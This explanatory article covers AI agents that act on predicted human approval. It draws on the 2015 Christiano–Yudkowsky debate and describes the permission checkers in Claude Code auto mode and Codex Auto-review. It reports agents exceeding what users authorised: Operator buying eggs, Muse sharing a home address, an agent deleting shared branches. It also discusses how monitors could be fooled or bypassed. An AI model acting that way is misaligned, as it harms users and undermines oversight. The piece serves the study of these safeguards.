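# Safety of AI systems that act on predictions of human approval

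## What it means to act on a prediction of approval

Some AI systems predict what a person would approve and act on that prediction instead of asking for permission or instructions. In 2015, researchers were discussing the idea as a design for very capable future machines. By 2026, it was in ordinary use. For example, a programmer can let a second model answer the permission prompts that a coding agent would otherwise send to a human. This saves the person time, but the system can do something the person would have refused, or something the person would have approved but should not have.

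In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an OpenAI agent that works a web browser by itself, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. While he was away from his computer, Operator bought the eggs without asking him. It spent $31.43, of which $13.19 was for the eggs and the rest for fees and a tip. OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and should get the user's confirmation before any purchase. Operator acted as though Fowler had already approved the purchase, but it is unknown whether the software computed any estimate of his answer.

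### Overseer, approval, prediction, optimisation

The overseer is the person whose approval the system predicts, here Fowler. Actual approval is the rating or permission the overseer would give if asked about a particular action, and predicted approval is the system's estimate of that answer. Optimisation means comparing many possible actions and taking the one with the highest score.

Approval of a proposed plan means the answer the overseer would give before the plan is carried out, not a verdict that the plan itself might bring about. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, takes up a contrast that the researcher Abram Demski drew in 2018. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is a training scheme that Byrnes doubts.) An agent that maximises the evaluation the overseer will eventually give can raise its score by deceiving or manipulating the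 overseer. If the agent instead tests each plan against the overseer's current judgement, a plan to brainwash the overseer generally scores badly, because the overseer, not yet brainwashed, would object to it.

An AI system predicts approval instead of asking for it mainly because there are too many questions to ask. Byrnes points out that a person going about the day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and no company could hire enough people to judge a capable AI's plans at that rate. A learned model therefore has to stand in for the overseer, which causes problems when its predictions differ from the overseer's actual judgments.

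### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) provides an older vocabulary for the same subject and sorts possible AI systems into "castes". The reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises the relevant ones.

An oracle does nothing but answer questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow one.

A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A good genie would follow what the person meant by the command, not just its wording.

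A sovereign AI acts in the world without waiting for orders, to pursue aims that may be long-term. An automated trading system is already a little like this.

Bostrom saw only a fine distinction between a genie, which carries out an order and then waits for the next, and a sovereign, which acts on its own. Predicting approval narrows the distinction further. Much of the case for genies depends on their waiting for people. *Task-directed AGI*, an AI alignment reference entry on Arbital, lists among a genie's advantages that it can query its user before and during a task. A genie that predicts the next order doesn't need to wait for it. From outside it may look much like a sovereign, although everything it does still depends on an estimate of what some person would say. The researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed in 2015 whether such a genie is about as safe as one that really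 asks.

### What the system predicts, and how it uses the prediction

"What the person would want" is too vague a target to build a system on. A system may predict what the person would tell it to do, which in the egg story is the instruction Fowler would have typed next. It may predict how the person would rate an action already under consideration, such as the rating Fowler would have given to a $31 carton. Or it may predict what the person would do in its place, which is what Fowler himself would have done on seeing the fees.

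The answers can differ a lot for the same person. People give orders whose results they would rate poorly once they saw the details. They also approve of things they would never have thought of or could not have done. A system that predicts what its overseer would do has to stay close to actions the overseer could take, whereas a system that predicts ratings can consider any action that a person or program can describe. In a post on Arbital, Christiano used the term "act-based agents" for systems based on approval, imitation, or a narrow form of value learning (inferring what a person wants), because all three concern a person's short-term preferences about actions. He said their shared drawback is that they have only as much foresight as the user.

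A system can act on its prediction by following the most likely answer, just as an assistant who is fairly sure the boss would say "book the usual hotel" books it. It can also search, scoring many candidate actions and taking the one with the highest predicted approval. Ryan Carey, commenting on Christiano's post on Arbital, thought that this difference determines how much optimism about such agents is justified. Christiano had argued that a rough model of a person is enough to avoid the worst outcomes, since even a rough model implies that the person would not approve of being killed. Carey agreed for actions that resemble those humans take, but wrote that a system that optimises can still run into extreme cases that nobody foresaw, some of them catastrophic.

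Carey's point applies even to an excellent predictor. A search that uses one can still end in disaster, and some notation helps to show how.

### Two gaps between the score and the truth

*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) proposes a "genie coefficient", which measures how far an agent's actions drift from what a person really meant. In one of the paper's cases, an agent got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. A single total like this can show that something went wrong, but finding out where requires splitting it into parts.

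For any action *a*, let P(*a*) be predicted approval, A(*a*) actual approval, and V(*a*) how good the action really is by the overseer's own values, all on one scale. Then

P(*a*) − V(*a*) = (P(*a*) − A(*a*)) + (A(*a*) − V(*a*)).

This holds because A(*a*) cancels. The difference P − A is prediction error, where the system misjudged what the overseer would say. The difference A − V is overseer error, where what the overseer would say is wrong by the overseer's own standards.

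Suppose an assistant has to arrange insurance for a woman's house by a river, and it has found three plans. It could renew her present policy at a modest discount. It could move her to an insurer that, unknown to the assistant, once treated her badly. Or it could buy a half-price policy whose small print excludes flood damage. She would be delighted with the half-price policy, because she would look at the price and not the small print.

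| Plan | P | A | V | Prediction error (P − A) | Overseer error (A − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Disliked insurer | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Half-price policy | 10 | 10 | −5 | 0 | 15 |

An assistant that maximises P buys the half-price policy. It correctly predicted that she would have given that plan a 10, so the whole 15-point gap is overseer error. An assistant with P equal to A for every plan would have bought the same policy.

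If the half-price policy is unavailable, the maximiser chooses the disliked insurer's plan, whose predicted approval is 9, and she gets a plan worth 3 when one worth 8 was available. The harm is smaller, and it is also of a different kind, because she would have refused this plan if the assistant had asked. The loss therefore comes entirely from prediction error, and with a perfect predictor the maximiser would have chosen the renewal.

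The predictor in this example is right about two plans out of three, and so is the woman. Yet in both rounds the search picked the plan that was judged wrongly. This is the selection effect, in which a search for the highest score tends to pick options whose score is too high. Yudkowsky calls the resulting problem Goodhart's Curse in the Arbital article of that name. When a system optimises a stand-in for somebody's true values, the search seeks out the cases where the stand-in exceeds those values.

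An assistant that followed the order the woman was most likely to give might have done better, even though she has the same blind spot. If she has a renewal letter and has never heard of the half-price policy, her most likely order is "renew it", and the renewal is worth 8. Her error about small print remains, but the assistant hasn't searched for an option that exploits it. This protection is limited, because if a neighbour mentions the cheap policy, her most likely order changes and the assistant buys that policy without any search.

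Real cases will often mix the two errors. A plan scored (10, 7, 1) has 3 points of prediction error and 6 of overseer error. The errors can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so two large errors can produce a small total. A workable test is to ask whether the system would have chosen the same harmful plan if all its predictions had been correct. If so, better prediction would not have prevented that choice.

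### Harm that has nothing to do with approval

Some failures belong under neither heading. When Fowler sent Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan, it reported one at $13 a month. The provider's page offered a plan costing $13 less than the $68 he was already paying, and Operator had missed the minus sign. This mistake did not involve predicting his approval. Any assistant that reads web pages could make it, including one that asks permission at every step.

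The egg purchase is harder to classify. Fowler had asked Operator to search for eggs and was alarmed when it bought them, so he would presumably have refused the purchase, and rightly. That rules out overseer error and leaves either a prediction error or a fault in the confirmation step unrelated to any prediction. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator occasionally failed to send confirmations, which suggests, but does not prove, that the fault was in that step.

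A case from the autumn of 2026 could be an example of either error. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying he was there, all without Robb's knowledge. If Muse had asked to share the address, Robb might have refused, in which case its conduct amounts to a prediction error. But he might also have agreed, seeing the request as a normal part of selling a keyboard and not picturing a stranger outside his house at night. In that case, a perfect prediction of his answer would have had the same result.

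### Why the label matters

More data about the overseer and better models can, at least in principle, reduce prediction error, but they do not reduce overseer error, which needs a different repair.

An experiment on data permissions gives a rough estimate of the size of both. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether to let the assistant share certain data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. In five of the questions, the researchers deliberately included data that the tool did not need, and every question came with a warning that the agent might collect too much.

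The researchers then built a model to predict the participants' decisions. With no record of a person's earlier choices, it was right 66.9% of the time. A history of one to four earlier queries improved accuracy by 10.8%, and the full system reached 85.1%, or 94.4% when it made only high-confidence predictions. As one would hope, prediction error shrank as the system learned more about the person.

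When participants mistook unneeded data for needed data, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A perfectly accurate predictor would reproduce every one of those decisions. Even when participants correctly saw that the data was unnecessary, they refused only 62.5% of the time. Not all of these approvals were strictly overseer errors, because Wu and colleagues judged necessity by what the tool required, and a person who needlessly shares the name of an office chat workspace may lose nothing. The scenarios were also imaginary, so no real personal data was at stake. Still, the 78.2% rate arose even though participants had just read a warning and no system was searching for requests they would wrongly accept.

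The study also shows why overseer error tends to go unmeasured. One can check a prediction of approval by asking the person, but checking the approval itself requires an independent standard of what is good for that person, which Wu and colleagues had to construct by hand for each tool. A developer who reports only that a system predicts its users' decisions well has measured P − A but not A − V.

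When a system optimises for approval, its designers can address overseer error either by changing the objective, so that the system no longer seeks the highest approval, or by using an overseer who knows more. The second approach has limits. Byrnes imagines an AI considering a plan about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase means nothing to its human supervisor, so the supervisor's approval or disapproval is a poor guide to whether the plan is good.

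If somebody shows the woman by the river the flood clause, her actual approval of the half-price policy drops from 10 to −5. But the assistant acts on its prediction of her approval, so if its model of her dates from before she read the clause, it still predicts a 10 and buys the policy. The same 15-point gap is now prediction error. If the model accounts for her reaction to the flood clause but not for her history with the insurer she dislikes, the assistant signs her up with that insurer. She gets the renewal only if she has read the flood clause and the model accounts for both her reaction to it and her history with the insurer.

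## A genie that follows predicted orders: the Christiano–Yudkowsky exchange of 2015

In December 2015, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how much safer an AI is when people give it orders in person. They were writing in the comments on Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence). Yudkowsky thought it was much safer. Christiano thought an AI that predicted the orders would be nearly as safe and far more practical, and he described how to build one from any working genie.

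The dispute grew out of a comparison between genies and sovereigns. Yudkowsky's genie takes short-term goals from people, tries to avoid unnecessary side effects, and describes its plans so people can check them before it acts. His sovereign acts on something like "coherent extrapolated volition", his term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He found it plausible that the genie is much easier to build safely, because it leaves many philosophically hard questions to people. But he allowed that going from genie to sovereign might add only 1% to the difficulty, if nearly all of it comes from other problems, such as getting an AI to do anything one specifies. Later in the thread he gave better than even odds that the sovereign is a lot harder.

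Christiano was interested in a machine that gets its goals by predicting what people would tell it, which fits neither description. Yudkowsky answered "Well, YES" when Christiano said that, as far as he could see, the only advantage of a genie over such a machine was that a genie makes no prediction errors about humans.

Christiano thought that advantage required too much human involvement. A genie needs a person to make every medium- or long-term decision. If that person relies on AI advisers that are also genies, each adviser needs human decisions of its own. With three advisers per decision and five layers of advisers, a single decision at the top requires 243 human decisions in the bottom layer alone.

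Christiano also doubted that a genie could avoid predicting people, arguing that to obey an instruction such as "do no harm", an AI has to predict what its user would call a harm. Yudkowsky countered that a cautious genie could make a burrito without any idea of what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. It would only have to avoid needless effects and report the large ones it expected, so that the user could check them. The genie would sometimes ask pointless questions, but Yudkowsky expected this rule to be much easier to teach than the whole of human value. He also warned that a naive version might end with the whole universe rearranged to minimise "impact". Christiano remained sceptical that this was the easier problem.

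Arbital's entry also lists a "behaviorist genie", which barely models human minds. Making it follow predicted orders would remove that limit, which is its main safety feature.

### The pseudo-genie and the two claims

Christiano described a way to convert a genie into what he called a pseudo-genie. For example, a genie might run a town's waterworks on an engineer's orders. Wherever it would consult her or give her a chance to step in, the pseudo-genie consults her only with some small probability. Otherwise it predicts her response and behaves as if she had given it. The checkers that now answer coding agents' permission prompts are a working version of this idea.

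He describes the mechanism more fully in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that might land heads 0.001% of the time. If the coin lands heads, the system sends the person the relevant context and collects a real answer; otherwise it contacts nobody. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions consults a human about ten times.

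In the essay, the person's real answer can arrive long after the decision. It still supplies training data and keeps the person in practice, but it may come too late to change what the system does. In the version Christiano first put to Yudkowsky, when the system does call the engineer, it carries out whatever instruction it receives, so only that version gives the engineer a chance to prevent a mistake.

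But if the delay lets the engineer spend hours on a question the machine answers in a second, the system can learn to predict her considered answer instead of her hurried one. A pseudo-genie might then be less affected by overseer error than the genie it replaces.

Christiano made a weak claim and a strong claim about the design:

- **Weak claim:** the pseudo-genie has a catastrophic failure only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie has a catastrophic failure.
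- **Strong claim:** if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie has a catastrophic failure only if it makes a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong" or the real genie has a catastrophic failure.

The weak claim resembles the split between prediction error and overseer error. If the engineer gives a disastrous order, a real genie that obeys it fails, and a pseudo-genie that correctly predicts the order fails in the same way. Christiano thought the weak claim was obvious but admitted that its relevance was less obvious, because even the best possible predictor is sometimes wrong. He hoped that very powerful systems would predict accurately in the situations that actually arise.

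The strong claim would be much more useful if it were true. Nobody can guarantee that a predictor will make no errors, but a developer might reasonably hope that it will make no glaring ones.

### Why Christiano was calm about errors

Christiano expected pseudo-genies to misjudge people, but he was not very worried because the resulting failures "don't look malignant". He feared a catastrophe in which an AI intelligently pursued alien goals, and he asked Yudkowsky why a mistake about a person would lead to that. Otherwise, the machine would just do something people did not quite want for a while, much like any other mistake it might make in its work.

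For example, Christiano fully expected that, barring exceptional circumstances, a pseudo-genie would not predict that he would give it instructions that predictably led to its killing him. As he argued about act-based agents in general, a rough model of a person is enough to predict that they would not give such instructions. He doubted that "losing effective control of the machines" was much subtler than being killed. He added that a classifier could learn to flag instructions that the person had even a 1% chance of objecting to vigorously.

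Yudkowsky replied "Yes!" when asked whether a pseudo-genie would predict instructions that led to Christiano's death. Christiano explains the reasoning behind this kind of worry in a comment on another Arbital page. A system that has watched a person make choices may conclude that she maximises expected utility, but get her utility function slightly wrong. In a new situation, it predicts that she will choose the plan that scores best by the wrong function, which might be a plan that kills her.

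Christiano was "not impressed". A human would find the prediction comically bad, so the question for him was how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He granted that it may look comic partly because humans are judging it.

This objection gives the explanation Christiano asked for. If the waterworks system misinterprets an order and leaves a valve open, the engineer closes it. But if the system predicts her orders by planning towards a goal she doesn't have, its mistake is a competent plan, which may be much harder to undo. Christiano's calm is reasonable for mistakes that resemble noise, but for planning mistakes it depends on the system recognising when it is uncertain, and neither man had evidence about how often a system would.

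Christiano himself described another way a malignant failure could happen, which he called the main new catastrophic risk he could see. The system predicts whatever will arrive as "the engineer's answer". Suppose it comes to believe that it is running inside a simulation, and that a hostile superintelligence is about to take the engineer's place there. Its best prediction is then whatever the superintelligence would order. If the belief is false, the system carries out that order in a real waterworks. Christiano said this left even the strong claim "far from perfect reassurance", and set the problem aside for the rest of the argument. The case is technically consistent with the strong claim, because the prediction would look obviously and badly wrong to anybody in the control room.

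### Critical moments and the ten barrels

In the comment *My weak claim is that the*, whose title quotes Christiano, Yudkowsky (2015) accepted Christiano's weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong" and then went through what could go wrong.

One of his worries was that most of the genies people would want to build could not make knowably reliable predictions at the most critical junctures, so most conversions would fail there. But he agreed that if somebody did have a genie that could reliably predict every order it would receive, turning it into a pseudo-genie would probably take much less work than building the genie had.

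Christiano was more hopeful about predictors. He argues in his essay that they never need superhuman ability, so good enough ones will certainly exist by the time AI is broadly human-level. They also don't need an example of everything, since someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them. But high average accuracy over many decisions is weak evidence of accuracy at critical junctures. The engineer may approve thousands of routine pump adjustments in a year and face one contaminated reservoir in her career, so a predictor could be right 99.9% of the time and still be wrong about the reservoir.

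Yudkowsky's reply to the strong claim depends on the word "obviously". He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, but that barrel holds white balls, and the human shouts that red is nothing like white.

Given what the AI had seen, "red" was a sensible prediction. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a run of cases, gives the tenth barrel a 10/11 (91%) chance of being red after nine red ones. Only somebody who can see inside would find the mistake obvious.

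The contents of the barrels stand for parts of human values and judgement that a reasoner cannot work out from the other parts. Yudkowsky's examples include basic values and a reluctance to give everything away to blackmail. An AI could settle on different answers in these areas, reflect on them at length and find nothing to correct. Yudkowsky made the same point in reply to Christiano's suggestion that a strictly superhuman AI would have no use for a human in the loop. Christiano thought people contributed abilities that early AI lacks, above all in reasoning about other people, while Yudkowsky thought even a far more able machine would still need people to point it in the right direction.

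Whether the strong claim holds in the barrel example depends on what "obviously wrong" means. If it means obvious to the human, the claim holds, because the human did shout. But then even a very good predictor can make obviously wrong predictions, so a developer can't rule them out by building one. If it means unreasonable given the data, the claim is false, because the prediction about the tenth barrel was reasonable and could still be fatal.

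Christiano's last comment in the thread does not address the barrel example, although he had already conceded that the predictions depend on the system's prior, meaning the assumptions it starts with. His 1% classifier would help in the literal case. By Laplace's rule, the chance of another colour after nine red barrels is 9%, so the system would stop and ask, and it would keep asking until it had seen 99 red barrels in a row. The classifier would not help if the system didn't know that the barrels contained anything to be uncertain about.

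### An objection that comes once in a hundred rounds

Yudkowsky worried more about small omissions that add up. He asked Christiano to imagine something important that a human would say in at least one of 100 rounds of commands. In any single round, the reasonable prediction is that the human won't say it, but if it goes unsaid in all 100 rounds, the result is a catastrophe.

Suppose that the waterworks' sensors slowly drift, and that in each round the engineer has a 1% chance of ordering somebody to test the water by hand. If the rounds are independent, she stays silent through all 100 with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that she orders at least one test is therefore

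1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A system that always acts on the engineer's most likely answer never orders a test. It matches her answer in 99% of rounds, and no test in any of the hundred rounds is even the most probable single sequence of answers. But the system never checks the drift, whereas the engineer would have left it unchecked through all hundred rounds 37% of the time.

The system could instead sample, drawing an answer at random according to its predicted probabilities. If it has estimated the 1% correctly, its simulated engineer orders a test about as often as the real one, and the chance of at least one test over 100 rounds returns to 63%. But sampling also reproduces her rare blunders, which following the most likely answer would filter out. It also works only if the system estimates small probabilities well. If the system puts the chance at 0.1% instead of 1%, a test comes up within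 100 rounds less than 10% of the time.

Consulting the real engineer helps less than one might expect. If the system calls her in 1% of rounds, the chance that it never calls her in 100 rounds is again 0.99^100, or about 37%. When it calls, she has only a 1% chance of ordering the test in that round, assuming she answers just the question in front of her. The chance that she orders the test at least once in 100 rounds is therefore 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. If she instead reviewed the whole record at every call, and always noticed that nobody had tested the water, that chance would be 63%. With Christiano's 0.001% chance of a call in each round, the system gets through 100 rounds without calling her 99.9% of the time.

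The table gives the chance that somebody orders a test at least once.

| How the system gets its orders | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer answers every round | 63% | 99.996% |
| Likeliest predicted answer | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, chance correctly put at 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| Sampling, chance wrongly put at 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Likeliest answer, plus real calls in 1% of rounds | 1% | 9.5% |

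Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a human who had not yet spoken would very likely speak in the hundredth round, so predicting silence then would clearly be an error. That is correct if the rounds aren't independent. Suppose the engineer is certain to order exactly one test and is equally likely to order it in any of the 100 rounds. After 98 silent rounds, the chance that she orders it in the 99th is 1/2. If she doesn't, she is certain to order it in the 100th, so a system that follows the most likely answer will order the test in time.

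But Yudkowsky thought that a system with only partial coverage of human behaviour might well make this kind of error. He also pointed out that there may be a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds, with no final one. If the chance of anything other than silence stays at 1%, silence remains the best guess in every round.

A system could keep a running total. By the 69th round, the chance that the engineer would have ordered a test has passed one half, and the system could raise the matter with her. This would take very few calls, but it works only for warnings that the system is already set up to count.

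He gave a related case in which a human is supposed to check for a problem from ten different angles. It may be reasonable to predict that she will miss it on any given check, even though she would normally catch it on at least one. If she misses each check 60% of the time, independently, she misses all ten only 0.6% of the time. A system that acts on the most likely answer for each check misses all ten every time. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because the checks that real people miss tend to be correlated. If a pseudo-genie could fail catastrophically that way, the real genie would probably fail somewhere too.

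Christiano's last comment left the one-in-a-hundred case unanswered, and that case refutes the strong claim if one judges predictions one at a time. Over 1,000 rounds, the real genie would miss the test about once in 23,000 runs. The pseudo-genie would miss it in every run, though no single prediction would look obviously bad. The claim can still hold if one judges the whole forecast, because predicting that this engineer will stay silent for 1,000 rounds is obviously wrong. A developer would then have to test long runs of predicted behaviour, not just individual answers.

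### Rounds that nobody lived through

The missing water test does not refute the weak claim, because at least one of those predictions was almost certainly inaccurate. Another of Yudkowsky's replies is a stronger objection. He accepted the claim only if the human would behave the same without having actually experienced the last 99 simulated questions.

Suppose an engineer who had worked through 99 rounds would have noticed the pressure rising slowly and ordered a shutdown in the hundredth. The pseudo-genie simulated those rounds, so if it calls her in the hundredth, she has only a summary of them. The summary shows a pressure within the permitted range, and she tells the system to carry on. A predictor that has learned from calls like this one correctly predicts "carry on", so the system continues and a water main bursts.

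The prediction was accurate, and the real genie would have shut the pumps down. So neither exception in the weak claim applies, yet the pseudo-genie has still failed. The claim holds only if an accurate prediction is defined as one that matches what the engineer would have said after living through every round. Christiano probably intended something close to this, since the system is supposed to stand in for the original consultations. But the random calls only provide data on how someone answers without having been through the earlier rounds, because no engineer has actually been through them.

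Christiano saw part of the difficulty, noting that the user of such a system would have to behave slightly differently from the user of an ordinary genie. In his essay, the system supplies context and the human can take a long time to decide. With a good enough record and enough time, the engineer might spot the trend more reliably than she would have on shift, and the pseudo-genie would then be safer than the ordinary one. This depends on how well a written history can replace experience, which one could test by giving the same decision to people who had lived through a series of rounds and people who had only read about them.

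Yudkowsky also required that the conversion not lead the system to choose what it shows people for the effect it will have on them. He thought that full coverage of human behaviour might be possible after a molecular-level examination of a programmer's brain, but that this would involve some "mindcrime", meaning harm to simulated people who are detailed enough to have experiences.

### Saying yes by mistake

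These objections all concern the quality of the predictions, but Yudkowsky's central objection, made earlier in the thread, would apply even if the predictions were perfect. He did not think Christiano's approval-based proposal had reached the point where it would kill the user only through a prediction error. He wrote that a design that did useful, world-changing things and killed nobody unless it got its facts wrong would be "a full in-principle solution to Friendly AI" (his name for AI that is safe and beneficial). He thought Christiano was assuming such a solution as one step in an argument.

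He sketched how he expected the conversation to go. Christiano would present a design. Yudkowsky would ask whether it would seek out a proposal that the user really would approve, by mistake, and that would then kill the user. Christiano would mention an extra feature that prevented this, and the exchange would repeat.

Christiano replied that he was claiming less. He said that if we have an AI that works well with human involvement, we can make another that works well with very little, provided that we can solve certain well-specified problems, mainly predicting people well enough. He called this one step of ten. Yudkowsky said that he mostly agreed, as long as "good enough" meant that the predictions were really accurate and not just reasonable given past data.

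The central objection mostly does not apply to the narrower claim, because mistaken approval counts as a failure of the real genie. Following a predicted order also differs from searching for the plan with the highest predicted approval. Christiano had said that approval-direction might raise concerns that imitation did not. He added that if a system optimised its plans to get past his classifier, which "should never ever happen", something might indeed go wrong.

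The weak claim does not settle whether a pseudo-genie is safe for its intended use, which is to make far more decisions than people have time for. Suppose that the engineer mistakenly approves a fatal plan once in a million consultations. A genie that asks her ten questions a day has a 0.4% chance of disaster in a year. A pseudo-genie that perfectly predicts her answers to a million questions in the same year has a 63% chance. The weak claim still holds, because a genie that asked her a million questions would fail just as often. But she could not answer that many, and the town could have learned little about the pseudo-genie's safety from the slower genie's record. All of the extra risk comes from the engineer's mistakes, so better prediction would not reduce it.

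The gap widens if designers change the genie itself because predictions are so easy to make. A real genie might show the engineer three plans. A system that can easily predict her verdict might run through 100,000 and put forward one that passes, which is the kind of search Yudkowsky feared. Christiano's argument covers only a pseudo-genie that consults its predicted human exactly where the original consulted the real one, so it doesn't show that a system that consults her more freely would be safe.

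### Whether to leave side effects to learning

Yudkowsky ended by guessing at a deeper disagreement. He thought that building a smarter-than-human AI on the first try without killing people was at least as hard as building a space shuttle, which explodes if a single O-ring is at the wrong temperature. He suspected that Christiano didn't share his feeling that enough minor-seeming flaws add up to "automatic death". Christiano agreed that they differed about the probability of doom, but thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research.

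The two approaches are clearest in another Arbital discussion, about an AI told to paint all cars pink. Christiano thought the AI should treat the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would want the cars painted but would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the AI could learn to avoid side effects along with the user's other preferences. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work out separately what it means for an AI to have a low impact.

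Christiano had several reasons for starting with learning. It turns vague philosophical problems into precise technical ones. Future researchers will have better learning systems, so present-day researchers should concentrate on whatever learning cannot solve. Hand-coding also has a poor record, and he thought that systems should now learn even how to reason about probabilities. He said that how hard each part would be to learn was an empirical question.

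Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, discusses the difficulty of specifying goals. One example is an AI that has to find a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic", such as building fleets of robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. The agenda acknowledges that naive attempts to formalize such a goal usually reward unintended behaviour. This is a reason not to expect a quick formal definition, but it doesn't show that a system would learn the right concept from examples.

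Yudkowsky worried that nobody would be able to settle the empirical question in time. If simple learning systems behaved badly, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix them. If they behaved well, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems had been too much like the training problems. Either way, the experiment would not test the assumption that mattered at the critical stage. Yudkowsky did not oppose pursuing both approaches in parallel.

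Christiano gives a partial answer to this in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If operators keep checking a random sample of a system's real decisions, and choose the sample after it has decided, the system cannot tell training cases from real ones, so if it behaves well on the first it must behave well on the second. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint about unrepresentative tests, at least for ordinary decisions, but it helps much less with rare ones. If a system makes one fatal decision in a million and its operators check 0.001% of its decisions, they have a one in 100,000 chance of checking the fatal one. Even that check is too late if their judgment arrives after the system has acted.

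In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano warned that a learned system's rare errors might come at the worst possible time. He saw problems both with abandoning supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and with waiting for a much deeper understanding of it. The remaining option he listed was to build systems that can survive a small number of such errors.

Another proposal, *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, replaces the coin with several predictors, and the system asks the human when they disagree. This directs her attention to doubtful cases, which random calls rarely do. The predictors may disagree when there is no time to wait for her, so the system also looks for questions on which they are likely to disagree later and asks her about those early. The scheme would help with Yudkowsky's barrels if at least one predictor had a basis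 for predicting something other than red. If they had all learned only from the first nine, they would agree about the tenth, and the system would not ask.

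## Coding agents whose permission prompts are answered by a model

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Early versions stopped before most risky steps to ask for the user's permission. In spring 2026, Anthropic released auto mode in Claude Code and OpenAI released Auto-review in Codex, and in both a second model answers these requests in the user's place. Both resemble Christiano's pseudo-genie, except that neither consults the user at random. The user usually hears from the second model only after it has refused something.

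### What reaches the checker

Claude Code sends only some actions to the checker. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), steps that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, which keeps a history of the code. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. Users can write rules that let particular commands skip the check, but auto mode suspends any rule it identifies as broad enough to let almost any command through.

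The checker first makes a quick yes-or-no decision about each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. This clears most actions. If the checker flags an action, it reviews the action again and reasons before deciding.

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and little else. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve a command. It also removes the output of commands, which may contain hostile text. As a result, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the checker can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

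Anthropic tested alternative inputs to the checker on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help does more than the user would approve. Adding the agent's prose and the command output made the checker worse. The checker caught the most overeager actions when given only the commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain folders and run local commands but normally can't reach the network. Actions within those limits aren't reviewed. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that a request to go beyond them goes to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. This reviewer reads the user's messages, command output and the agent's visible updates, and it can look up missing facts. It therefore has more information than Anthropic's checker, but that information includes the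 kinds of text that Anthropic removed as a precaution.

### How a checker decides that the user has agreed

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a code project, and copies can exist on the user's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this because the request was vague, the deletion would have been irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

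The checker's instructions treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Deleting the shared branches would serve the user's goal of tidying up, but that doesn't mean the user authorised it. Similarly, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order.

Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026 gives more detailed rules. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, a force push overwrites the shared history of a branch, so "you can force-push" does not permit one unless the user also names the branch. The permission then covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it. But the checker finds the prohibition by rereading the conversation each time, so it can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long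 session and drops that message.

OpenAI's reviewer weighs the user's intent together with the likely damage, and it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. Both products combine an estimate of what the user has authorised with a policy that the company wrote in advance. Anthropic's policy started with more than twenty rules about what to block. A checker that simply predicted the user's answer might have allowed those branches to be deleted, because a busy user who saw the prompt might well have clicked yes.

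After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three blocks in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. A Codex user can override a block, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

### What the companies measured

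Anthropic ran the March version of its checker on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The checker also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed. The set is also small, so about nine misses is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 9% to 30%.

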